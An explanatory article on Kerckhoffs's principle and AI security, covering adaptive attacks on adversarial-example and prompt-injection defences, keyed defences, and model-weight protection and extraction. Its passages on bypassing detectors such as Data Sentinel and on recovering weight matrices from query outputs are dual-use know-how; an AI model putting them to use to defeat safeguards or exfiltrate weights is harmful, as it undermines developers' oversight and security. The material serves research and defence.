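# Kerckhoffs's principle in AI security and the protection of model weights

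## What Kerckhoffs wrote and what counts as a key

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a system must remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is a small piece of secret information, such as a string of random digits, that can be changed. The rule comes from nineteenth-century military cryptography, and most civilian ciphers now follow it, so their designs are public and only their keys are secret. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the rule to judge defences against people who try to make AI systems misbehave, and they invoke it when they argue about whether developers should guard or publish model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's architecture (the layout of its computations) they determine what it does.

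### The essay of 1883

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch-born linguist who taught German at a business school in Paris. His essay *La cryptographie militaire*, published in two parts in the *Journal des sciences militaires* in January and February 1883, surveyed the ciphers of his day and showed how to break many of them.

The telegraph made the subject urgent. Messengers had once carried enciphered dispatches, and clerks at either end looked the words up in a codebook, a private dictionary that replaces each word or phrase with a number. Guillot (2013), in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, explains that the telegraph turned the protection of single messages into the protection of a whole communication network, with many ranks and many operators. Codebooks suited such a network badly. A codebook gives no protection once the enemy has a copy, and Kerckhoffs pointed out that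 the enemy could buy a printed one. Keeping codebooks secret also hampered their owners. In January 1871, the Prussian general Werder could not immediately read a dispatch from the King of Prussia's headquarters because the codebook was in a trunk on a distant wagon.

The better codebooks already had something like a key. The correspondents rearranged the digits of each code number by an agreed rule and then added an agreed number. Kerckhoffs showed that this protected messages only while the book stayed secret. Suppose the enemy has the book and guesses that two groups in an intercepted message, 9645 and 7457, stand for "colonel" and "regiment". The book lists those words as 4913 and 2734. Swapping the digits within each pair gives 9431 and 7243, and subtracting these from the intercepted groups gives 214 both times. The swap and the number 214 are the entire key, so guessing two words lets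 the enemy read every message sent under it.

Kerckhoffs set six conditions for a cipher that an army could rely on:

1. The system must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and its capture must do no harm.
3. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
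6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

The second condition now carries his name. Its two halves are "Il faut qu'il n'exige pas le secret" and "qu'il puisse sans inconvénient tomber entre les mains de l'ennemi". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, translates them as "must not require secrecy" and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". By secrecy Kerckhoffs meant secrecy of the material part of the system (tables, dictionaries, mechanical devices), not of the key. He wrote that one could see the problem without suspecting the clerks of treason, because a system in too many hands could be lost in any engagement involving one of its holders.

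Kerckhoffs reported that everyone accepted the last three conditions but that people in authority disputed the first three. The objectors said that orders in the field are outdated within hours, so a cipher that stays unbroken for three or four hours is good enough, especially if the army can change keys. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the relieving army, and that one broken message exposes all the others under the same key. He was also less confident about changing keys than his third rule suggests. He called the ability essential, but also an "avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign.

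### Why a key makes a better secret than a design

Every security system keeps something secret, and Guillot concludes from the second rule that it should be whatever is easiest to change if it gets out. An army can replace a compromised key by generating and distributing another, but to replace a compromised design it has to invent a new one, test it, build it and get it to everyone who used the old one. A design is also harder to keep secret, since every machine and operator carries a copy of it.

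Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people often forget the key-replacement clause of the third rule. The second rule makes little sense without that clause, because a "key" that nobody can replace is only another secret that will one day leak. In *Security Through Obscurity* (2008), a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, Eugene Spafford notes that an attacker who works out a secret algorithm may tell no one and go on exploiting it. No one changes designs on a schedule, but users who change their keys on a schedule shut out anyone who has stolen an old key, even if the theft was never noticed.

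The computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out another advantage in a comment on Spafford's post. The owner of a random key can calculate exactly how likely an adversary is to guess it, but nobody can do the same for an algorithm.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon formally defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, with the key selecting one of them. He assumed throughout that "the enemy knows the system being used", which cryptographers shorten to "the enemy knows the system" and call Shannon's maxim. He considered the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, and answered that his definition already covers much of this ignorance. If the enemy is unsure which of several known ciphers is in use, the choice of cipher can be treated as part of the key.

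That answer lets us measure how much security a defender gains by hiding a design. Suppose the defender uses a cipher with a 128-bit key and also conceals which of eight well-known ciphers it is, all with keys of that length. An attacker who tries everything must now test 8 × 2^128 = 2^131 combinations instead of 2^128, so the concealment adds 3 bits. It adds less if the attacker knows that some ciphers are more likely than others. If one has a probability of one half and the other seven share the rest equally, the uncertainty about the choice is about 2.4 bits. The defender could have gained the full 3 bits by making the key three bits longer, and could then have replaced those bits along with the rest of the key. Little security is lost if the choice of cipher leaks, because a machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would still need about ten trillion years to try all 2^128.

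The sum works only for ciphers the enemy has heard of, because the enemy cannot assign a probability to a wholly new design. For new designs, Shannon argued instead that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out.

A cipher can have a large number of keys and still be weak, which is why Kerckhoffs needed his first rule as well. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! keys, or roughly 2^88. Yet Shannon calculated that about thirty letters of an intercepted English message are normally enough to leave only one solution.

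### Three claims under one name

People cite Kerckhoffs for at least three different propositions: that a system's security must not depend on the secrecy of its design, that its designers should publish the design, and that nothing about a system should be secret. His second rule contains only the claim about dependence. Petitcolas, who put the essay online, adds the caution that the method need not be public, and that its makers need only consider it public while they create it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, likewise treats publication as a separate decision, one that turns on who is able to review a design and who stands to gain from seeing it. (The security case for publishing AI models comes later.)

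Kerckhoffs's rules presuppose a secret key, so he cannot have thought that nothing should be secret. His attitude to publication was mixed. In the first part of the essay, he urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, pupils could pass on to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. He also wanted officers to learn codebreaking so that they would stop making blunders that give keys away. This goes well beyond the second rule. But near the end of the second part, he praised a new enciphering device that met all his conditions, including the one about not needing secrecy, and then declined to describe it for reasons of "haute convenance" (high propriety).

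The passage that Guillot presents as an amusing contradiction is funny but not strictly contradictory, because the owner of a device that would remain secure if published may still prefer not to publish it.

Experts also conflate the claims. In *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* (2002), Bellovin and Bush quoted the second rule to support open discussion of weaknesses. The rule does not establish that open discussion is a good policy, though it may well be one. Steven Bellovin made the distinction more carefully in a 2009 comment, reprinted in the online encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. He said Kerckhoffs had only told people to build systems that stay secure when the enemy has a copy, and had not told them to publish everything or to keep everything secret.

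### Relying on obscurity and adding it

Security through obscurity means relying on the secrecy of a system's design as its main protection. Spafford, who helped to popularise the slogan against it, argued in the CERIAS post that people had come to misuse the slogan. He objected to defenders making secrecy their primary protection, but accepted that hiding details makes an attacker work harder and that the probing needed to uncover them may give the attacker away. Bellovin agreed that there is nothing wrong with an extra hurdle. He gave the example of the wartime British codebreakers attacking the German Enigma machine, who were delayed because they did not know how the keyboard connected to the rotors.

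In principle, there is an easy test for whether a system's owners relied on obscurity or only added it as an extra protection. They relied on it if publishing the full design would make the system insecure.

Classified government ciphers are hard to judge because outsiders cannot run the test. The US National Security Agency (NSA) long kept its ciphers secret. Schneier's explanation is that the agency wanted to keep Cold War adversaries from benefiting from its expertise, and did not need the secrecy for its own security. Bellovin's comment fits this account. A former official at the NSA's computer security centre told him that people there assumed that serial number 1 of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. Designers who work on that assumption are following the second rule, even if they keep their designs secret.

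The entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* makes an exception for major intelligence agencies, whose claims that their secret ciphers are good deserve a hearing because the agencies employ their own codebreakers to examine them. But in 2002 Schneier could not think of a single cryptographic system developed in secret in which outside cryptographers had found no flaws once it was disclosed, and he counted the NSA's Skipjack cipher among the flawed. A secret cipher can therefore comply fully with Kerckhoffs's principle, but outsiders have to trust that it does.

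Schneier also noted that cryptography is unusual because its mathematics lets a designer put all the necessary secrecy into one key. Airline security depends on dozens of separate secrets, from the design of the cockpit door to the settings of the bomb detectors. Different groups of people know each of them, and nobody can compress them into a key. For such systems he could offer only a weaker guideline, to keep the number of secrets as small as possible. He added that if security requires a secret design, that design is part of the key, and its owners should guard it as such. That may be the only option in some cases, but it leaves them with a large key that many people know and that is hard to change.

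### From ciphers to AI

The maxim reached writing on AI safety largely as part of the broader idea of a "security mindset". Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008) illustrates this with a toy ant farm whose maker posts live ants to any address a customer fills in. Most people see this as a convenience, but a security professional notices that it lets a customer send ants to somebody else. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, took up the phrase in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue whose characters discuss how to protect a file of passwords. One proposes encrypting the file. The other objects that this "just duplicates the problem at one remove", because the computer must then store the decryption key somewhere, and an attacker may steal that as well. A better design checks passwords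 without storing them.

The exchange is a useful reminder to readers of Kerckhoffs that moving a secret into a key helps only if the key is easier to protect than what it replaces. Bellovin repeats a friend's comparison of insecurity to entropy, which no one can destroy but anyone can move around. Encryption helps because a few keys are easier to guard than many kilometres of cable.

Writers on AI alignment also cite Shannon's maxim, sometimes to criticize it. One objection is that developers have some say in what kind of AI they build, so planning for the worst imaginable opponent may make the problem look harder than it is.

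That is a dispute about the threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. In attacks on AI systems, what the attacker knows usually depends on which of two kinds of access they have. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of a model and its parameters, including the weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access resembles Shannon's maxim that the enemy knows the whole system, except that Shannon's enemy still lacks the key. If a model has no key, an attacker with white-box access already knows everything about it. Shannon had described the equivalent among ciphers, a system with only one possible key, which has no secrecy.

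## Testing machine-learning defences against attackers who know them

Researchers apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning mainly when they test defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system err. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) gives a typical case. A neural network labelled a photograph "tabby" with 48% confidence, then "mosquito net" with 99.99% confidence after AprilPyone and Kiya added a little noise to the pixels.

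### The worst case and the permitted secret

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out how to test a defence against such inputs. One common measure of robustness is the worst-case loss:

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x,\,y}\Big[\max_{z\,:\,d(x,z)<\varepsilon} L(f(z),\,y)\Big]$$

The input x might be a photograph, and y is its correct label. The model is f, and the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker replaces x with the altered input z that makes the loss largest, chosen from those whose distance from x, d(x, z), is less than ε. For images, ε often limits how far any single pixel may change. The symbol E averages this largest loss over inputs drawn from the data, and a good defence keeps that average low.

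Testers can easily estimate an average by sampling, but they cannot try every possible z to find the maximum. Instead, they run an attack and record the worst input it finds. The true worst case is at least that bad and may be much worse, so a weak attack makes a weak defence look strong. Random testing is no substitute for an attack. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

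An attack's strength depends partly on what the attacker knows. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, Carlini and colleagues say testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even if the attacker has only black-box access to the model. The defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but it must be easily replaceable, so that the defender can efficiently generate a new secret after a leak, and nonextractable, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

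Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to the model's output. Suppose a classifier gives a picture scores of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The defender adds the secret vector (0.1, −0.3, 0.2) and reports 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3. An attacker who has the model can compute the original scores and subtract them from the reported ones to find the vector. After this one query, the attacker can undo the defence on every later input.

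Randomness is a legitimate secret if the defender draws it afresh for each input. The attacker knows the distribution but cannot predict the next draw, even after learning the last one. The defence may still fail, since the attacker can look for an input that fools the model under most draws.

Fixed secrets can also leak when simple subtraction won't reveal them. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) describes an attack on software that detects hidden marks in AI-generated images. The attack recovered a detector's secret transformation using a number of queries that grows with the square of the image representation's size. At the size the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses, the budget was about 268 million queries, and the run took about 23 hours on five graphics processors. A public service might well notice that many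 queries. The same attack revealed nothing useful about the secret in the new scheme the paper proposes.

### Masked gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. A defence can make this method fail by correcting the model's errors, or merely by making the gradient useless. In the second case, called gradient masking, the adversarial examples still exist but the usual search no longer finds them.

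Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box security, and seven relied on masked gradients. If a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, the researchers ran that step normally but used the gradient of a similar, smoother function. For defences that transformed the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Where a long chain of computations made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in different variables. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, and reduced four of the seven to 0% accuracy under attack.

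The designs of these defences were published, so they did not depend on secrecy in the ordinary sense. But they worked only against attackers who did not use the published designs to plan their attacks.

Adversarial training did better. In this method, developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. The best-known version did not mask gradients and kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. This was an improvement, but a classifier that gets more than half of its images wrong under attack is not secure.

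### Thirteen more defences

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to defeat. Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for studying attackers unaware of the defence, and the field largely adopted this view. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

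They then took thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and circumvented every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original evaluations. Many defenders had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that did not reliably indicate success, so even a perfect search could have failed.

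One of the thirteen defences, called k-Winners Take All, kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. This made the network's predictions change abruptly in response to tiny changes in the input, which destroyed the gradient. Its designers intended this effect, although Athalye and colleagues had shown two years earlier that masking the gradient gave little protection.

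Tramèr and colleagues criticised the evidence for the defences but did not claim that the ideas behind them were worthless, and some versions may yet help. Assuming that the attacker knows the design is only a start, because somebody then has to work out how an attacker would use that knowledge. They concluded that this work cannot be automated. It falls first to the defence's designers, who least want the attack to succeed.

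### Defences for language models

The same problem returned with large language models. Their developers worry about jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content it should refuse, and about prompt injections, in which third-party text, such as text on a web page, hijacks a model working for someone else. Many defences against both had been tested only against fixed lists of known attacks.

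Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences. They used gradient methods, a language model trained to write better attacks, an evolutionary search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

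| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
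| Checks for tampering using hidden information | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

The last row matters most for Kerckhoffs's principle. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request and looks for suspicious repetition. An attack that used no knowledge of this defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore reduced the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attempts still succeeded.

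Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret string while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats failure as a sign of tampering. The attackers beat this check without learning the string, by finding inputs that redirected the model's work but still let it repeat the string. The defender can change the string at will, as with a key, but a key gives security only if attackers cannot get in without it.

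Nasr and colleagues, whose study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, cite Kerckhoffs for a second assumption, that the attacker has ample computing power. This assumption owes more to his first rule, that a system must be unbreakable in practice, than to his second. They argue that a defence is not hard to break in the way a cipher is if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. The results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not how much computing power that takes. The success rates also come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The researchers still saw some use for detectors, which stop unsophisticated attacks.

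Attackers can make up for a lack of inside knowledge by watching what happens and trying again. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) set language models to attack other language models in 21 scenarios. On the first attempt, the attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and still rising. A smaller experiment separated the effect of learning from that of repetition. With 15 attempts in each contest, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none.

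*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injections on seven agents that browse the web. Fixed injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise each injection, with up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to 30.66% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65.23% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and at least 78% against the other five. Attacks that needed Sonnet 5 to change something in an application, rather than just give a wrong answer, succeeded only 7.90% of the time.

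### Defences with a secret key

These defences may fail because they have no proper key. For example, *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes an attacker who measures a shared chip's power consumption to recognise the images that another user's AI system is processing on it. The researchers tried distorting the power signal according to a fixed, public rule, then, citing Kerckhoffs, let the attacker retrain on distorted signals. At the strongest setting, one attacking model's accuracy recovered from 45.5% to 56.5%. The researchers concluded that a fixed public rule is obfuscation, and did not claim that it was secure against an attacker who knows it.

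The obvious way to protect a defence from attackers who know how it works is to make it depend on a secret key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) tried this in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, citing Kerckhoffs's second rule as their basis. They saw little point in defending against an attacker who knows everything, because every secure algorithm relies on a secret.

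In their design, a key determines the order in which the system shuffles an image's pixels before classifying it. The designers train the classifier on images shuffled the same way. The attacker may know the architecture and the training data and may see the classifier's answers, but not the key or the values inside the system. Each classifier gets its own key, so stealing one from a self-driving car would not expose the rest. The defence worked well in their tests on small grey pictures of digits and clothing. AprilPyone and Kiya noted that on larger collections accuracy drops significantly even without an attack, because shuffling every pixel destroys the picture's spatial information.

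AprilPyone and Kiya instead scrambled pixels within small blocks. They let the attacker have the model's weights and claimed that their key passed both of Carlini and colleagues' tests. Their best version scored 91.48% under attack on CIFAR-10, against 92.30% on clean images. But their claim overstates how easily the key can be replaced. Generating a new key is easy, but the owner has to retrain the model before using it. Kerckhoffs wanted a key that correspondents could change at will, whereas changing this one involves some of the inconvenience of changing a design.

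Two years later, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) reported a more serious problem, an attack that reduced the block-shuffling version's accuracy to 0%. Rusu and colleagues used the classifier's weights and training data to train a substitute for the secret step, without looking for the key, and then searched for adversarial examples with the substitute in place. Taran and colleagues had explicitly assumed that an attacker could not train such a "bypass" in reasonable time.

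Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defence with a 64-bit key. The classifier was over 93% accurate with the right key and 57% accurate with the best of 100,000 random guesses, so the key held up well against random guessing. Their bypass attack still cut accuracy to about 35% when they limited the change to each pixel, and to about 61% when they limited the overall change. They did not claim that the classifier was robust.

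The best known attack on a well-designed cipher is not much better than trying every key, so a longer key adds security. But an attacker may be able to find an input that fools a classifier using only an approximate imitation of its secret step, and a longer key does not prevent that.

Researchers are still working on such designs. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) concedes that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier keyed defence and proposes using several secret components. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that depends on a fixed secret string of bits, and considers an attacker who knows everything else and averages over guesses about the string. This is the right kind of attacker to consider, but results so far suggest that evaluations should also test whether an attacker needs to know or guess the string at all.

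### Do white-box tests cover black-box attacks?

Carlini and colleagues wrote that white-box evaluation "implies robustness to black-box adversaries, but not the other way around". Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues disagreed in *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). In cryptography, a system that is secure against an attacker who knows more is also secure against one who knows less, but a machine-learning defence with masked gradients can survive white-box attacks that use the gradient and still fail against a black-box attack that does not. In the paper's tests of nine defences against attackers who could not see the parameters, seven improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence.

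The 2019 claim holds for a model that withstands all possible white-box attacks. Such a model must also withstand black-box attacks, because anyone with white-box access can run those too. But no test includes all possible attacks, so the claim doesn't hold for test results. A model may pass the usual white-box attacks only because they got stuck before finding an input that fools it.

Carlini and colleagues knew this. In their checklist, they advise testers to try attacks that do not use gradients, and they treat it as strong evidence of masking if those attacks do better than gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues had listed this as one of five symptoms of masking. A defence can show none of the five and still be masking its gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, after researchers had begun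 to treat a clean result as proof that there was no masking.

### Do real attackers know this much?

Practitioners complain instead that hardly anyone uses white-box attacks against real systems. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls such attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because their owners guard the parameters closely.

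*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that Facebook has four layers of defence against spam, and that the content classifier researchers tend to attack is only the last. Earlier layers check for automation, illegitimate accounts and abnormal behaviour, and spammers usually cannot tell which layer blocked them.

They also examined web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. They went through about 4,600 before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks in those 100 were crude, such as blurred logos, cropped images and restyled company names. The researchers admit they cannot be certain how the pages were made. The sample would also have missed any adversarial example good enough to make the detector confident that a page was harmless.

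Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the usual tests do harm. In their view, giving the attacker unrestricted access isolates the model from the system around it and requires the model to be near-perfect. This also rules out defences that would work in practice, such as detecting the conspicuous probing that most attacks require. *Adaptive Adversaries* provides some support for this. Attackers succeeded in 57.4% of contests against defenders that started afresh each time and 31.5% against defenders that remembered earlier rounds.

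One reply is that these tests can also advance scientific understanding. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish research with that aim from research on real vulnerabilities, and ask researchers to state which they are doing. Small changes to images are a poor model of what criminals do, but defending against them is a well-defined problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade.

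The practitioners' evidence also gives little reason to rely on obscurity. The crude phishing pages did confuse the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which participants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors whose workings they could not see. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the winners needed only 320 queries. Some attackers may forgo computing gradients because they can evade detectors without doing so.

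The realism objection is strongest against the assumption of unlimited access, which is not part of Kerckhoffs's principle. Under the principle, defenders assume that the attacker knows the design, but they can still limit queries, watch for probing or suspend accounts. Testers can include all of these measures in the system under attack, provided they tell the attacker about them, because a query limit that works only while attackers are unaware of it offers little protection.

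## Whether model weights are a key, part of the system, or the thing protected

The developers of the strongest AI models keep the weights secret, and critics sometimes dismiss this as security through obscurity. On the forum Hacker News, for example, the user luiscosio described work on protecting models from theft by hostile states. Another user objected that attackers can always reach a model indirectly by querying it, so locking up the weights felt like "the ai version of security through obfuscation".

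The charge of obscurity is hard to assess until we know what the weights correspond to in a cipher. If they are the key, their owner may keep them secret, but they have to work well as a key. If they are part of the system, the owner must assume that the enemy has them. They could also be what the system protects, like an encrypted message, and keeping a message secret is not considered obscurity.

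### Weights as a key

Shannon defined a cipher as a family of transformations from which a key selects one. This gives some support to the idea that weights are a key, because they select one function from the family that an architecture defines.

Weights also resemble private keys in that few people need direct access to them. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, makes this point in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He adds that companies routinely protect the keys of root certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, even though a stolen key could be worth billions of dollars.

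These keys do sometimes fail. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites DigiNotar, a certificate authority that attackers breached in 2011, exposing the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Browser makers could respond by refusing to trust DigiNotar's certificates, but nobody can make a stolen model useless in the same way.

Model weights can't be replaced the way a compromised key can. Retraining is expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Even free retraining would not help much, because the stolen copy would still work. To run it, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing reports about Meta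 in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

Weights also fail the test of being impossible to extract through queries. Two queries are enough to recover both parameters of a toy model that computes y = wx + b, since x = 0 returns b and x = 1 returns w + b. Large models are much harder to extract, but a careless interface can leak part of one. In its last step, a language model typically multiplies an internal list of numbers by a matrix to get a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If the internal list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, every list of scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. An attacker who collects enough complete lists of scores can work out how many patterns there are and recover the matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Brundage acknowledges that some companies' interfaces have let outsiders steal parts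 of models, but he considers this a solvable technical problem.

Distillation is harder to prevent. It trains one model on another's outputs, which copies some of the other model's abilities without copying its weights. RAND recommends watching for suspicious query patterns across many accounts and blocking them. Brundage doubts that developers can do much more without making their products less useful. An eavesdropper can learn nothing useful about the key from a good cipher's output, but customers pay for a model's outputs because they display its abilities.

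But distillation has limits. Brundage had not seen conclusive evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, but he notes that even if it did, R1 still performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He expects some attackers will still want the actual weights.

### Weights as part of the system

The objection on Hacker News makes most sense if weights are part of the system. On that view, keeping them secret only hides flaws that a determined attacker will find anyway. Kerckhoffs's second rule is then hard to meet, because a model's safeguards would have to work against someone who has the weights.

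Most safeguards against misuse stop working if someone steals the model's weights. A company that hosts a model can screen requests, block answers and suspend accounts, but these safeguards run on the company's computers, and a thief can run the model without them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests puts the safeguard into the weights, but the thief can train the model further to remove it. RAND considers misuse without restrictions or monitoring "eminently feasible" for anyone who has the weights.

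Whether relying on secret weights breaches Kerckhoffs's principle depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that a model is safe no matter who has its weights, testers should give attackers the weights and let them retrain it. A developer who claims only that the hosted service is safe can assume that the weights stay secret, but should state that assumption and protect the weights accordingly.

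Even the hosted service may depend on obscurity. Someone with stolen weights can use gradients to develop jailbreaks in private and then try them on the service. If the service resists jailbreaks only because attackers lack the weights, its security depends on a large secret that the developer cannot quickly replace.

The objection goes too far, though, because querying a model is not equivalent to possessing it. The owner of a hosted model can limit, record and refuse queries, but has no control over a stolen copy. In reply, luiscosio said that some researchers no longer assume unlimited querying and are designing very narrow connections for future models, using serial, optical or audio channels. luiscosio did not present these as practical for today's models.

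### Weights as the thing protected

Security specialists mostly treat weights as an asset to protect. RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the "critical assets" that a laboratory must defend. Kerckhoffs's principle then applies to the access rules, locks and encryption that protect the weights. These must still work when a thief has read the security plan.

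Confidential computing could do this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the rest of the computer cannot read. In RAND's version, this area generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key never leaves it. Only approved and audited code can run there, and that code outputs only the model's responses. The parts then match those of a cipher, with a small key, the chip and code as the system, and the weights as the message. Anthropic's white paper on designing such systems includes a threat model and a procedure for loading the model.

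The technology is still incomplete. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial threat models still excluded such attacks in 2026, and that existing systems cannot stop an attacker from extracting data by combining operations that are each permitted. Changing the key protects only the copies the owner still controls, so it does not help once a thief has a decrypted copy.

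The comparison with a message also explains why a company can keep a method secret without relying on obscurity for security. Suppose a laboratory finds a cheaper way to train models and keeps it secret because it is valuable. If the method leaks, competitors gain, but the laboratory's servers are as secure as before. Now suppose the laboratory also has a secret filter for harmful requests, and anyone who learns how it works can get past it. That filter depends on its design staying secret, which Kerckhoffs's principle warns against.

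Some methods are worth keeping secret because they could help people build weapons. Public safety then depends on a secret, but the secret is still the thing being protected, and Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't determine whether anyone should publish it.

### Releasing weights that need a key

A developer may want to distribute weights that work only with a small key, so that customers can run the model on their own machines but need permission to do so. Ordinary encryption alone does not achieve this, because the customer's computer must decrypt the weights to use them, and the customer can then keep or share the decrypted copy. Yudkowsky's character raised the same problem about encrypting a password file.

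RAND's solution is a sealed device modelled on the hardware that guards the keys of certificate authorities. It would run and fine-tune the model but could not output the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024.

Other schemes would alter the weights instead of relying on special hardware. Suppose a developer shuffles the 4,096 columns of a weight matrix and gives paying customers the correct order as a key. There are 4,096! possible orders, or more than 2^43,000, so nobody will guess the right one. But the simple substitution cipher also has a huge number of keys, and it can be broken without trying them all. The shuffled matrix still contains all the original numbers, and an attacker may be able to work out the order from patterns in the neighbouring layers. The attacker could also train a substitute for the missing step, as Rusu and colleagues did.

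An attacker may not need a perfect repair, because a slightly damaged model can still be useful, whereas a good cipher produces gibberish if a single bit of the key is wrong. The right test of such a scheme is therefore how much it costs someone who knows the method and has the altered weights to restore most of the model's abilities. If that costs far less than training a model from scratch, the scheme fails to protect most of the model. A paying customer can also defeat the scheme by undoing the shuffle and passing on the restored weights.

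### Whether bulk makes a secret easier to keep

Cryptographers prefer small secrets, and model weights are enormous. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes. GuidePoint Security's *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* mentions a model with 750 billion parameters, which take up 1.5 terabytes when stored at 16 bits each. Compressed to 4 bits each, they still take up 375 gigabytes, nearly 12 billion times the size of the key.

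Brundage sees this bulk as an advantage for the defender. He imagines a thief copying a trillion parameters by hand, one per second, which would take about 32,000 years. But a one-gigabit-per-second connection could move the 375 gigabytes in 50 minutes, and the file would fit on a portable drive. Bulk therefore helps only if the owner limits how fast data leaves and keeps storage devices out of the building.

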